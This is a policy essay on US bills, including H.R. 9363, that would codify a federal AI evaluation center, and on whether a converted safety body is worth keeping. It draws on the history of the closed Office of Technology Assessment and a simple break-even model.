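The committee worked from the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), a complete replacement text dated 22 June. Under this text, the center "shall" measure risks from AI systems, help companies and agencies exchange information about reducing those risks, and support activities to ensure continued American leadership in AI.

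The risks include "national security risks and economic security risks". The word "including" leaves room for others, and the bill doesn't define economic security. A cyberattack that shuts down banks would surely count as an economic security risk, and a future director might argue that a Chinese company's growing market share does too.

The director's duties are more specific, and the director would have to evaluate AI systems developed in the United States as well as those from hostile countries. This would be a real protection, because no law requires such tests now. But the bill sets no minimum number of tests, so one a year might be enough to comply. The protection also depends on which systems are "covered". The director would have 180 days to publish a definition, in coordination with the White House science office, the Director of National Intelligence and CISA.

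Access to models would remain voluntary. The center must create a process for agreements with developers outside hostile countries, but no developer has to sign one, and the bill doesn't mention testing before release.

Under the bill's "Optional publication" clause, the director "may" release an evaluation when he or she considers it appropriate, so the June 2026 halt would have been lawful if the director had agreed to it. A director who refused would have little protection, because the bill provides no fixed term and no safeguard against dismissal. The Commerce Secretary must appoint a qualified person within three months of enactment, but the bill sets no deadline for replacing a director who leaves, so the long vacancy of 2026 could happen again.

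The bill's confidentiality rules could restrict the center more than they protect it. The center could not publish information from a developer without the developer's consent, and no government could use that information to regulate the developer's related activities. This might encourage companies to share more. But suppose the center tests an unreleased model and finds that its safeguards fail. The result arguably isn't information "provided" by the company, because the center produced it, but the company could reply that it supplied the model. If courts agreed with the company, developers could legally block the center from publishing the reports most likely to embarrass them.

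The bill gives the center no exclusive function. Its clause against duplication bars the center's director from repeating other NIST work but does not limit the National Security Agency or the Treasury. The bill does entitle the director to take part in any interagency process on AI policy that the president's executive office convenes. With this right, the director could have claimed a place in the talks on Executive Order 14409, but not a vote.

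The same clause lets the director send recommendations directly to the National Security Council and the White House science office. This would give a public legal basis to part of the center's reported informal channel to the White House, but it wouldn't prohibit the White House from sending instructions back.

Congress would authorise $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2032, twice the center's present budget. The amount would stay the same for six years, so the law itself would drift if testing became more expensive. The center could hire at most 15 experts under special pay rules.

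Finally, the whole section would expire five years after enactment. If the bill became law on 31 December 2026, the center's legal basis would end three months into the last fiscal year for which the bill authorises money. The Commerce Department could presumably keep a center running after that date, as it does now, but this law would not require it to.

### How the text changed, and where it stands

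The sponsors softened the bill before the committee voted. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), a draft printed on 16 June, required the director to publish standards, guidelines and best practices. The substitute dropped that duty. It also replaced the instruction to "ensure" American leadership with one to "support activities to ensure" it, which is more realistic for a small testing center.

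Other changes were mixed. The draft let the center define the covered systems without other agencies, while the substitute involved the intelligence director and others. The substitute also directs the center to follow the publication review process used by NIST's laboratories. This could favour scientific review over political clearance, but it applies only as far as the director finds it "practicable and appropriate".

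The committee then adopted three amendments by voice vote, according to the House Science Committee. One concerns standards for AI agents, another adds research on explaining and interpreting models, and a third directs the center to assess trends in AI systems that do AI research autonomously. These brought the bill closer to the concerns about loss of control that had led governments to create the first institutes. Members withdrew the amendment for $100 million a year, along with proposals for assessments of child safety and for more freedom to hire experts. The chairman, Brian Babin, supported a larger budget but worried about the bill's chances and told members not to "undermine future progress on the bill", Roll Call reported.

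The bill then seems to have stalled. In early August, Modern Action, a legislation tracker, still listed the committee vote as the latest action. If the bill isn't law when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will control both chambers by then, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The unanimous vote suggests the center could win support again under either party.

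### The Senate bill and other routes

Four senators, two from each party, had introduced their own version in February. The U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) has an explicit mission clause, under which the center would "assist the private sector and agencies in developing voluntary best practices" for assessing AI. It lists 17 functions, from protecting AI systems against cyberattacks to drawing up a list of occupations for which workers need training. According to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Revive Bill to Codify Federal AI Standards Center*, a Senate committee approved a version in 2024.

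The table compares the House substitute of 22 June, before the committee's amendments, with the Senate bill's section on the center.

| Subject | H.R. 9363 | Senate bill |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluating American models | Required | Required for AI systems in general |
| Evaluating hostile countries' models | Required | Not named |
| Access to models | Voluntary agreements | Public or volunteered information |
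| Safety research | Partly required, through work on robustness and interpretability | Partly required, through work on reliability and weapons risks |
| Publishing evaluations | Permitted | No duty; grouped, anonymous data permitted |
| Supporting American leadership in AI | Required | Not listed |
| Labelling synthetic content | Left out | Required |
| Work with foreign counterparts | Permitted | Required |
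| Resisting foreign regulation | Left out | Left out |
| Funding | $20 million a year | No sum |
| End date | Five years after enactment | None |

The Senate bill would protect some work better than the House bill. For example, it would make labelling synthetic content a legal function of the center. NIST reportedly dropped that work from the consortium's agreement in 2025. But the mission clause describes the center's role mainly as helping people who write best practices, so a director could follow it faithfully while doing little independent testing of new models.

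The Senate bill also lets companies designate their information as confidential, so that only the center could see it. This would stop security agencies from quietly taking over the center's evidence, but it would also stop the center from warning those agencies about a dangerous model if the company objected.

Other House proposals would change the center's place in government. In June, Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan released a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would have authorised $100 million a year for the center for three years, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the center would have certified the independent organisations that audit developers.

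In July the same two members introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which would impose duties on developers. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, rather than the center, would have the power to license auditors. The new official might rely heavily on the center's evaluators, but this would still be layering, this time by statute. Lau and colleagues report that Trahan has since been reworking the bill and may go ahead without Obernolte.

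Congress could also add the center to the annual defence bill, as it did with the 2020 law that H.R. 9363 would amend. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that by mid-October the House had passed its version for 2027 and a Senate committee had approved another. The AI provisions that members were trying to attach in November concerned chip exports, and it is unclear whether the final bill will cover the center. This route would be fast, but it might leave little time to debate whether the center "shall" or "may" publish its evaluations.

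### The risk of entrenching a changed mission

If Congress had passed a law in 2024, it would have protected a body whose declared purpose was safety. That year the House science committee approved a bill for a center to lead in evaluating the "robustness, resilience, and safety" of AI systems, according to Tech Policy Press' *Nine AI Bills Pass US House Science Space and Technology Committee*. H.R. 9363 has nearly the same official title but omits those words, and the substitute does not contain the word "safety" at all.

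Putting the center into law now could therefore make the changes of 2025 harder to reverse. As things stand, a future Commerce Secretary could quickly rewrite the task list to restore the original mission. If H.R. 9363 passed, the center would still have to support American leadership and compare the country's AI with that of its rivals. The administration that changed the mission seems comfortable with such a law. Kratsios told Congress in January that establishing the center in law was an "important part of the larger AI agenda", MeriTalk reported.

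Obernolte argued mainly for continuity. He thought it unhealthy for each administration to create a new agency, and said the center had kept many of the same functions. Continuity is a good reason to give the center a legal basis, but it doesn't settle which version of the mission Congress should make permanent.

The text of H.R. 9363 is less one-sided than this history suggests. It would require the center to evaluate American models, and it omits the 2025 task of resisting foreign regulation. Its list of duties also ends with anything else the director considers necessary for the center's three activities. One of these is measuring risks of any kind, so a director who cared about loss of control could study it. The bill would set a legal minimum of duties without preventing a later director from adding safety work.

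The legal minimum matters more in a small organisation, though. If the center has $20 million and a few dozen staff, the required comparisons with foreign AI come first, and optional work gets whatever time is left. Publication is optional, and so is most research on losing control of AI, apart from what the committee's amendments add. The greater danger is probably that the law would make these tasks the easiest to cut, not that it would forbid them.

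The five-year limit reduces this danger because it would give Congress a date on which to correct a mission it had come to regret. But the limit also weakens the center's protection against abolition.

### Flexible or precise wording?

One argument for flexible wording is that the field changes quickly. H.R. 9363 names seven threats, including jailbreaks and "model serialization attacks", which hide malicious code in the file that stores a model. Some of these may matter little in five years, but the word "including" in the bill lets the center study others.

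The FRONTIER Act shows how a precise rule can become outdated. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and the new Under Secretary could raise that threshold but not lower it. If developers learned to train equally dangerous models with a tenth of that computing power, the law would not cover those models until Congress amended it.

Flexible wording can also help a body survive hostile leaders. A team that studies whether models deceive their operators can describe its work as "reliability" and continue, whereas a legal duty to do "AI safety" research might have made it an obvious target in 2025. Vague wording may also have helped produce a unanimous committee vote. But it also makes it harder for outsiders to prove that a new director has abandoned the mission. According to Hacker, a vague law that is hard to repeal encourages opponents to convert the body.

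When a statute defines a duty precisely, it is easier to see if an institution has abandoned it. If the law required at least ten evaluations of American models a year, Congress could count them. But staff might choose ten easy models to reach the target. A strict duty to publish could also reveal methods of attack or discourage developers from volunteering their models. Precise duties are also harder to pass into law and slower to update.

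Legislators could leave a law's list of risks open but be exact about process, for instance by requiring a public summary within 90 days of a tested model's release. If the center withheld details, it would have to tell Congress how many findings it had held back and why. The deadline should run from the model's release, because a director could avoid one that ran from the end of the test by never declaring the evaluation finished. Legislators could close another gap by requiring the center to list every model it had begun to test.

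Even a careful statute would leave the most important choices to people. The law can require a director, but it can't ensure that the Commerce Secretary appoints someone who wants to find dangers. Allowing the director to be removed only for good cause would make the post more independent, but in 2020 the Supreme Court struck down that protection for the single head of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, an independent agency with wide powers to regulate. A court might treat the center's director differently, because the director would have no regulatory power and would answer to a Cabinet secretary, but Congress couldn't count on it.

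## Is a converted safety body better than none?

Officials have already partly converted the US center, and no law protects its mission. People who valued its original purpose therefore have to decide whether the center is still worth defending. Closing it would end whatever useful testing it still does, but keeping it may lead people to believe that the government checks AI models more carefully than it does.

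In 1995 the US Congress closed the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), a small body that advised it on science and technology, by ending its funding, but left the office's founding law in force. OTA had not been converted first, so its closure can't show whether a converted body does harm. It is better evidence about how hard it is to bring back a closed body.

### The argument for keeping the body

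1. The body still has experts, contacts with developers and access to secure facilities.
2. It still does some useful work.
3. A later government might restore its original mission.
4. Restoring the mission would take less time than building a new body.

Most people who have publicly discussed the US center's future want to keep it. In June 2026 Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, told reporters that the center could do sophisticated testing and had relationships with leading companies, according to Hindustan Times. That month City Journal's *Keep the Mission, Expand the Resources* (2026), from the free-market Manhattan Institute, argued that the center had the right focus but needed more capacity. Representative Jay Obernolte and the advocate Brad Carson had already defended it as a continuation of the earlier institute.

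These supporters rely mainly on the first two premises. They think the center has kept a worthwhile mission, so they don't need to predict a reversal. Anyone who thinks the mission has changed for the worse also needs the third and fourth premises, which are harder to establish.

### The argument for closing it

1. The body's existence makes people think that somebody is checking AI models properly.
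2. This belief weakens the demand for real oversight.
3. Officials use the body's scientific reputation to support other goals, such as promoting the country's AI industry.
4. While the body exists, legislators are less likely to create a better one.

Nobody appears to have called for abolishing the center on these grounds. The cost-cutters who threatened its staff in 2025 wanted a smaller government. David Sacks, a White House adviser, objected to too much oversight, warning that overzealous testing could slow the release of new models no matter who ran it.

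The closest argument comes from Serena Oduro of the research group Data & Society. In *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America's Most Vulnerable*, Oduro (2025) objected that the renamed center would serve industry, whereas its predecessor was supposed to work with academics and civil society too. She also argued that the problem began before the renaming. At a NIST workshop in November 2023, she asked that every working group consider concerns such as bias and discrimination. NIST didn't adopt the idea, and it turned a proposed group on society and technology into one on safety and security.

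Her account complicates the third premise for keeping the center, because the value of a reversal depends on which earlier mission someone wants back. A future Commerce Secretary who restored the 2024 mission would satisfy people worried about dangerous capabilities, but not necessarily people worried about discrimination.

### What the events of 2025 and 2026 support

Keeping the center in 2025 soon proved useful. Anthropic's Mythos model raised alarm in April 2026, and in May the center announced new testing agreements with three developers. Expansión's *Trump impone el "filtro" del gobierno* (2026), drawing on AFP reporting, said that Mythos appeared to have triggered the administration's policy change. The government already had evaluators who had worked with developers for almost two years. This supports the first premise for keeping a converted body and shows that an administration's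 interest in testing can return quickly.

The agreements are weaker evidence than their timing suggests, because they built on earlier partnerships and the parties may have begun to renegotiate them before Mythos. Also, if the administration had closed the center in 2025, the government would still have had some ability to test whether models could carry out cyberattacks. Expansión relayed American reports that the NSA had access to Mythos and was running its own tests.

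In June, a month after the agreements, officials told the center to stop publishing its assessments. The alarm over Mythos had renewed the demand for testing but had not made the government more open about the results. Someone who mainly wants officials to understand AI risks can count the May agreements as a partial success, but the June instruction matters more if the goal is to warn the public.

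The center's early history suggests roughly how long a replacement would take to set up. The government announced the institute in November 2023, signed its first access agreements nine months later, and published its first report on a named model about a year after the announcement. A Commerce Secretary could rewrite an existing center's task list in a day. Restoring an intact center might therefore save most of a year, during which developers can release several generations of models. The time saved shrinks as evaluators leave, because a new task list doesn't bring them back.

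The November 2026 elections made some reversal more likely. Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues, and members of both parties started an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. But the Commerce Secretary still controls the center's tasks, and Trump's term runs until January 2029. The Democrats don't have enough seats to override a veto on their own. They can hold hearings or attach conditions to the center's funding, but a full reversal before 2029 would probably need the administration's consent.

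### Does the center block something better?

Demand for oversight continued in 2026, which suggests that the center had not absorbed it. Obernolte and Lori Trahan drafted a bill that would have required the largest developers to undergo outside audits twice a year, with penalties of up to $1 million a day for violations. Lau, Frame and Lennett (2026), in *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, also reported that Anthropic's Dario Amodei had proposed mandatory third-party testing. In an NBC exit poll in November, more than half of voters said AI and data centers had strongly influenced their choice.

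However, the demand might have been stronger without the center. A survey experiment could help settle this. Researchers could tell a random half of a sample that a government center tests AI models, tell the other half nothing, then ask everyone whether Congress should make testing compulsory. Lower support in the first group would be direct evidence of false assurance.

The center also does not seem to have stopped legislators from planning a successor, and they have mostly used it as a starting point. According to Transformer, H.R. 9363 also calls for a study of moving the center out of NIST, and the draft by Obernolte and Trahan would have moved it. Closing the center would leave these plans with nothing to build on, which could make a successor less likely. But Obernolte and Trahan's later FRONTIER Act relies on a new official instead, which suggests that they could manage without the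 center.

The claim that officials borrow the center's reputation has better support. The Commerce Secretary used its DeepSeek report to promote American AI. But the report also contained useful security findings, and closing the center would have prevented both the findings and this use of its reputation.

### What Congress lost in 1995

Congress set up OTA in 1972 because members felt outmatched by the experts in the executive branch. In its last full year it had $21.3 million and a limit of 143 staff. It had produced about 750 assessments, background papers and other documents, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*.

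OTA was most useful when an official or company made a technical claim that members of Congress couldn't check. In 1983 the Reagan administration wanted to use lie detectors more widely to investigate leaks. OTA found that the machines registered signs of stress but couldn't reliably show whether deception had caused it, and Congress temporarily blocked the expansion. The New Republic's *It’s Time to Bring Back Congress’s Nerd Squad* adds that in a 1990 survey of congressional staff, half found the office very useful and nobody found it "not useful".

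OTA also had weaknesses. Some reports took 18 months or more and arrived after the decisions they were meant to inform. Republicans suspected bias, especially after the office criticised President Reagan's missile defence plan. But the main argument for closing OTA was that it duplicated other organisations' work. Representative Ron Packard, who led the subcommittee behind the cut, admitted that the office had "done a good job". *Science, Technology, and Democracy* (2024), from Harvard's Ash Center, describes the saving from closing OTA as largely symbolic.

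Members of Congress expected the National Academies, the Congressional Research Service and the General Accounting Office (now the Government Accountability Office, or GAO) to take over. Congress did at first ask the National Academies for more reports, requesting 59 in 1997 and 1998 compared with the usual 22 or so per two-year Congress, but the number had fallen back by 2001–02. The Academies' studies took 18 months on average, and negotiating the contract often took another six to nine months.

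GAO did better, but it took about a quarter of a century to restore part of OTA's capacity to Congress. It began a pilot assessment in 2002, seven years after OTA closed, and produced 16 assessments by the end of 2019, less than one a year. OTA produced 750 documents, but many were shorter papers, so comparing the totals is unfair. In 2019 GAO created a dedicated science and technology team and planned to expand it from 49 analysts to as many as 140.

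Companies have filled some of the remaining gap. Transformer's *How to fill Congress’s AI knowledge gap* reports that congressional offices without technical expertise rely on briefings sponsored by AI companies. The loss of OTA is only one cause, since committee staff also fell by 38 per cent between 1981 and 2015.

### Why nobody revived it

Supporters tried to save OTA before it closed and began trying to revive it almost immediately afterward. According to *The Scientist*, one bill by the physicist and congressman Rush Holt disappeared like its predecessors. In 2019 the House voted to give OTA $6 million, less than a fifth of its 1995 budget after inflation, but the final law left the money out. Members introduced revival bills in 2019, 2022 and 2023, and another on 29 October 2026, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Bill Seeks to Revive Congressional Technology Office*.

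The latest bill would amend the 1972 law instead of creating a new agency. Leaving the law in force has therefore made drafting easier, but the legal basis was never the main obstacle to reviving the office. FedScoop's *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress’ tech expertise office is underway* reports that the bill specifies no funding.

GAO's progress also weakened the case for reviving OTA, though GAO was only a partial substitute. In 2018 Congress ordered a study of its own need for scientific advice, which the National Academy of Public Administration carried out. The Academy didn't evaluate reopening OTA, because Congress had spent years building up GAO instead. This episode is the best historical support for the fourth premise of the case for abolition, that a weaker body can crowd out a better one.

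But the same history is a stronger argument against closing a body in the hope of a successor. For decades after 1995, Congress had neither OTA nor anything of similar size. The comparison with the US center is imperfect, because a serious AI incident could create demand for testing much faster than anything did for general scientific advice. Britain turned a new taskforce into a working institute in about seven months once ministers wanted one.

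### A break-even calculation

A simple formula shows how the two arguments trade off. Let *s* be the value of the useful work a converted body still does, and *F* the harm from false assurance. Let *q* be the chance that a later government restores the mission, and *R* what the body's retained capacity would then be worth. Closing the body raises the chance of a better successor by *r*, and the successor would be worth *N*. Keeping the body is the better choice if

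*s* + *qR* − *F* > *rN*.

The units are arbitrary, so only the relative sizes matter. Suppose *s* is 1, *R* is 10, *F* is 3 and *N* is 15. If closing the body makes a successor 20 percentage points more likely, *rN* is 3, and *q* must exceed 0.5 to justify keeping it. If closing it adds only 5 points, *rN* is 0.75 and *q* needs to exceed only 0.275.

The table shows how the required value of *q* changes with the other assumptions. In the last two rows, the body loses a fifth of its remaining capacity every year while it waits for a reversal.

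| Assumptions | *q* needed if *r* = 0.05 | *q* needed if *r* = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 0.275 | 0.5 |
| No false assurance (*F* = 0) | Any value | 0.2 |
| Twice the false assurance (*F* = 6) | 0.575 | 0.8 |
| Reversal after two years (*R* = 6.4) | 0.43 | 0.78 |
| Reversal after four years (*R* = 4.1) | 0.67 | None is high enough |

For the US center, *r* is probably closer to 0.05 than to 0.2, because legislators are building on the center and OTA's closure led to no comparable successor. A reversal needs only a willing Commerce Secretary, and a new president takes office in 2029, so a *q* above 0.275 seems plausible. On these guesses, keeping the center is better for now, but the margin is small and disappears if most of the evaluators leave before the reversal.

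The formula also treats the decision as final. In practice, a government can keep a body this year and close it next year, but OTA shows that reopening a closed one is hard. This is a reason to wait when the numbers are close. However, defenders may give the same reason every year, however little of the body remains. To guard against this, they could set a date and a condition in advance. For example, they might stop defending the center if a new administration has not resumed regular publication by the end of 2029.

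### Moving the work elsewhere

Reformers could also preserve the testing by moving it out of the center. Some lawmakers have considered transferring the work to the Energy, Defense or State Department, Transformer reported, partly because the Commerce Department's job of promoting growth can conflict with safety. The Energy Department already has national-security expertise and a supercomputing agreement with AI companies. But a security agency may be less open. The civilian center used to share its findings with the public and other researchers, and analysts told the Wall Street Journal that this was unlikely to continue if security agencies gained more control.

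The reported plan to bring three of the center's senior officials into the White House is a smaller move. According to CNA, a White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department. The three might gain influence, but the evaluators left behind would have even less leadership.

OTA's closure shows how a transfer can fail. One proposal would have moved its functions to the Congressional Research Service, along with $15 million of its $22 million budget and about 140 of its 190 jobs. Senate appropriators objected that the merger would harm the Research Service, and neither the money nor the staff moved. If Congress moves the center's work, it should move the evaluators and the budget at the same time. Developers might also have to sign new agreements, which would give them a chance to ask for weaker terms.

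### Evaluators outside government

Another option is to leave testing to private auditors and non-profits. The Federation of American Scientists argues that recent Supreme Court decisions, including *Loper Bright*, have reduced the independence and expertise of federal agencies. This is one reason it wants outside auditors to do the technical work under its proposed clearinghouse.

Outside evaluators would be harder for a single administration to redirect. If officials silenced one, others could keep publishing. But the clearinghouse would be a government body, and a new director could convert it by accrediting only lenient auditors. Unlike the center's government partners, private evaluators may also lack the classified knowledge needed to judge whether a model's advice on weapons is dangerous.

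*Can The Office Of Technology Assessment Be Privatized?* (Coates) also raised the question after Congress voted to close OTA. In 2006 Jon Peha, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, pointed out that universities rarely produced their work when Congress needed it, and that members had to suspect outside authors of hidden agendas. AI evaluators face similar doubts if developers pay them. They would probably work better alongside a public body than in place of one, because each can check the other's results.

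### Should the staff resign?

People inside a converted body face a similar choice about whether to stay. An evaluator who stays preserves the body's capacity, can argue against bad decisions, and will be there if the mission changes back. But the evaluator's name on a report also lends credibility to whatever officials do with it. In such a small center, one person's decision can matter a great deal.

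A public resignation over a specific event, such as an order to delete a correct finding, deprives the body of some expertise but reduces false assurance, because outsiders learn that something is wrong. A quiet resignation removes the same expertise without alerting the public. It lowers *s* and *R* in the formula but leaves *F* unchanged, which makes it the worst outcome for both sides of the argument. According to Financial Express, the Commerce Department gave no reason for Chris Fall's departure as director in July 2026. As far as the public could tell, his departure was of this kind, though he may have had an ordinary reason for leaving.

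Staff can also stay and report a problem. Federal law generally protects employees who tell an inspector general about illegal conduct or a substantial danger to public safety, though special rules apply to classified material. The protection doesn't always feel adequate. The two former officials who told the Associated Press about the center's informal reporting to the White House asked for anonymity because they feared repercussions for people still working there, ABC News reported. An evaluator who is unsure whether to stay could write down which orders would justify leaving before months of small compromises make each new one seem normal.
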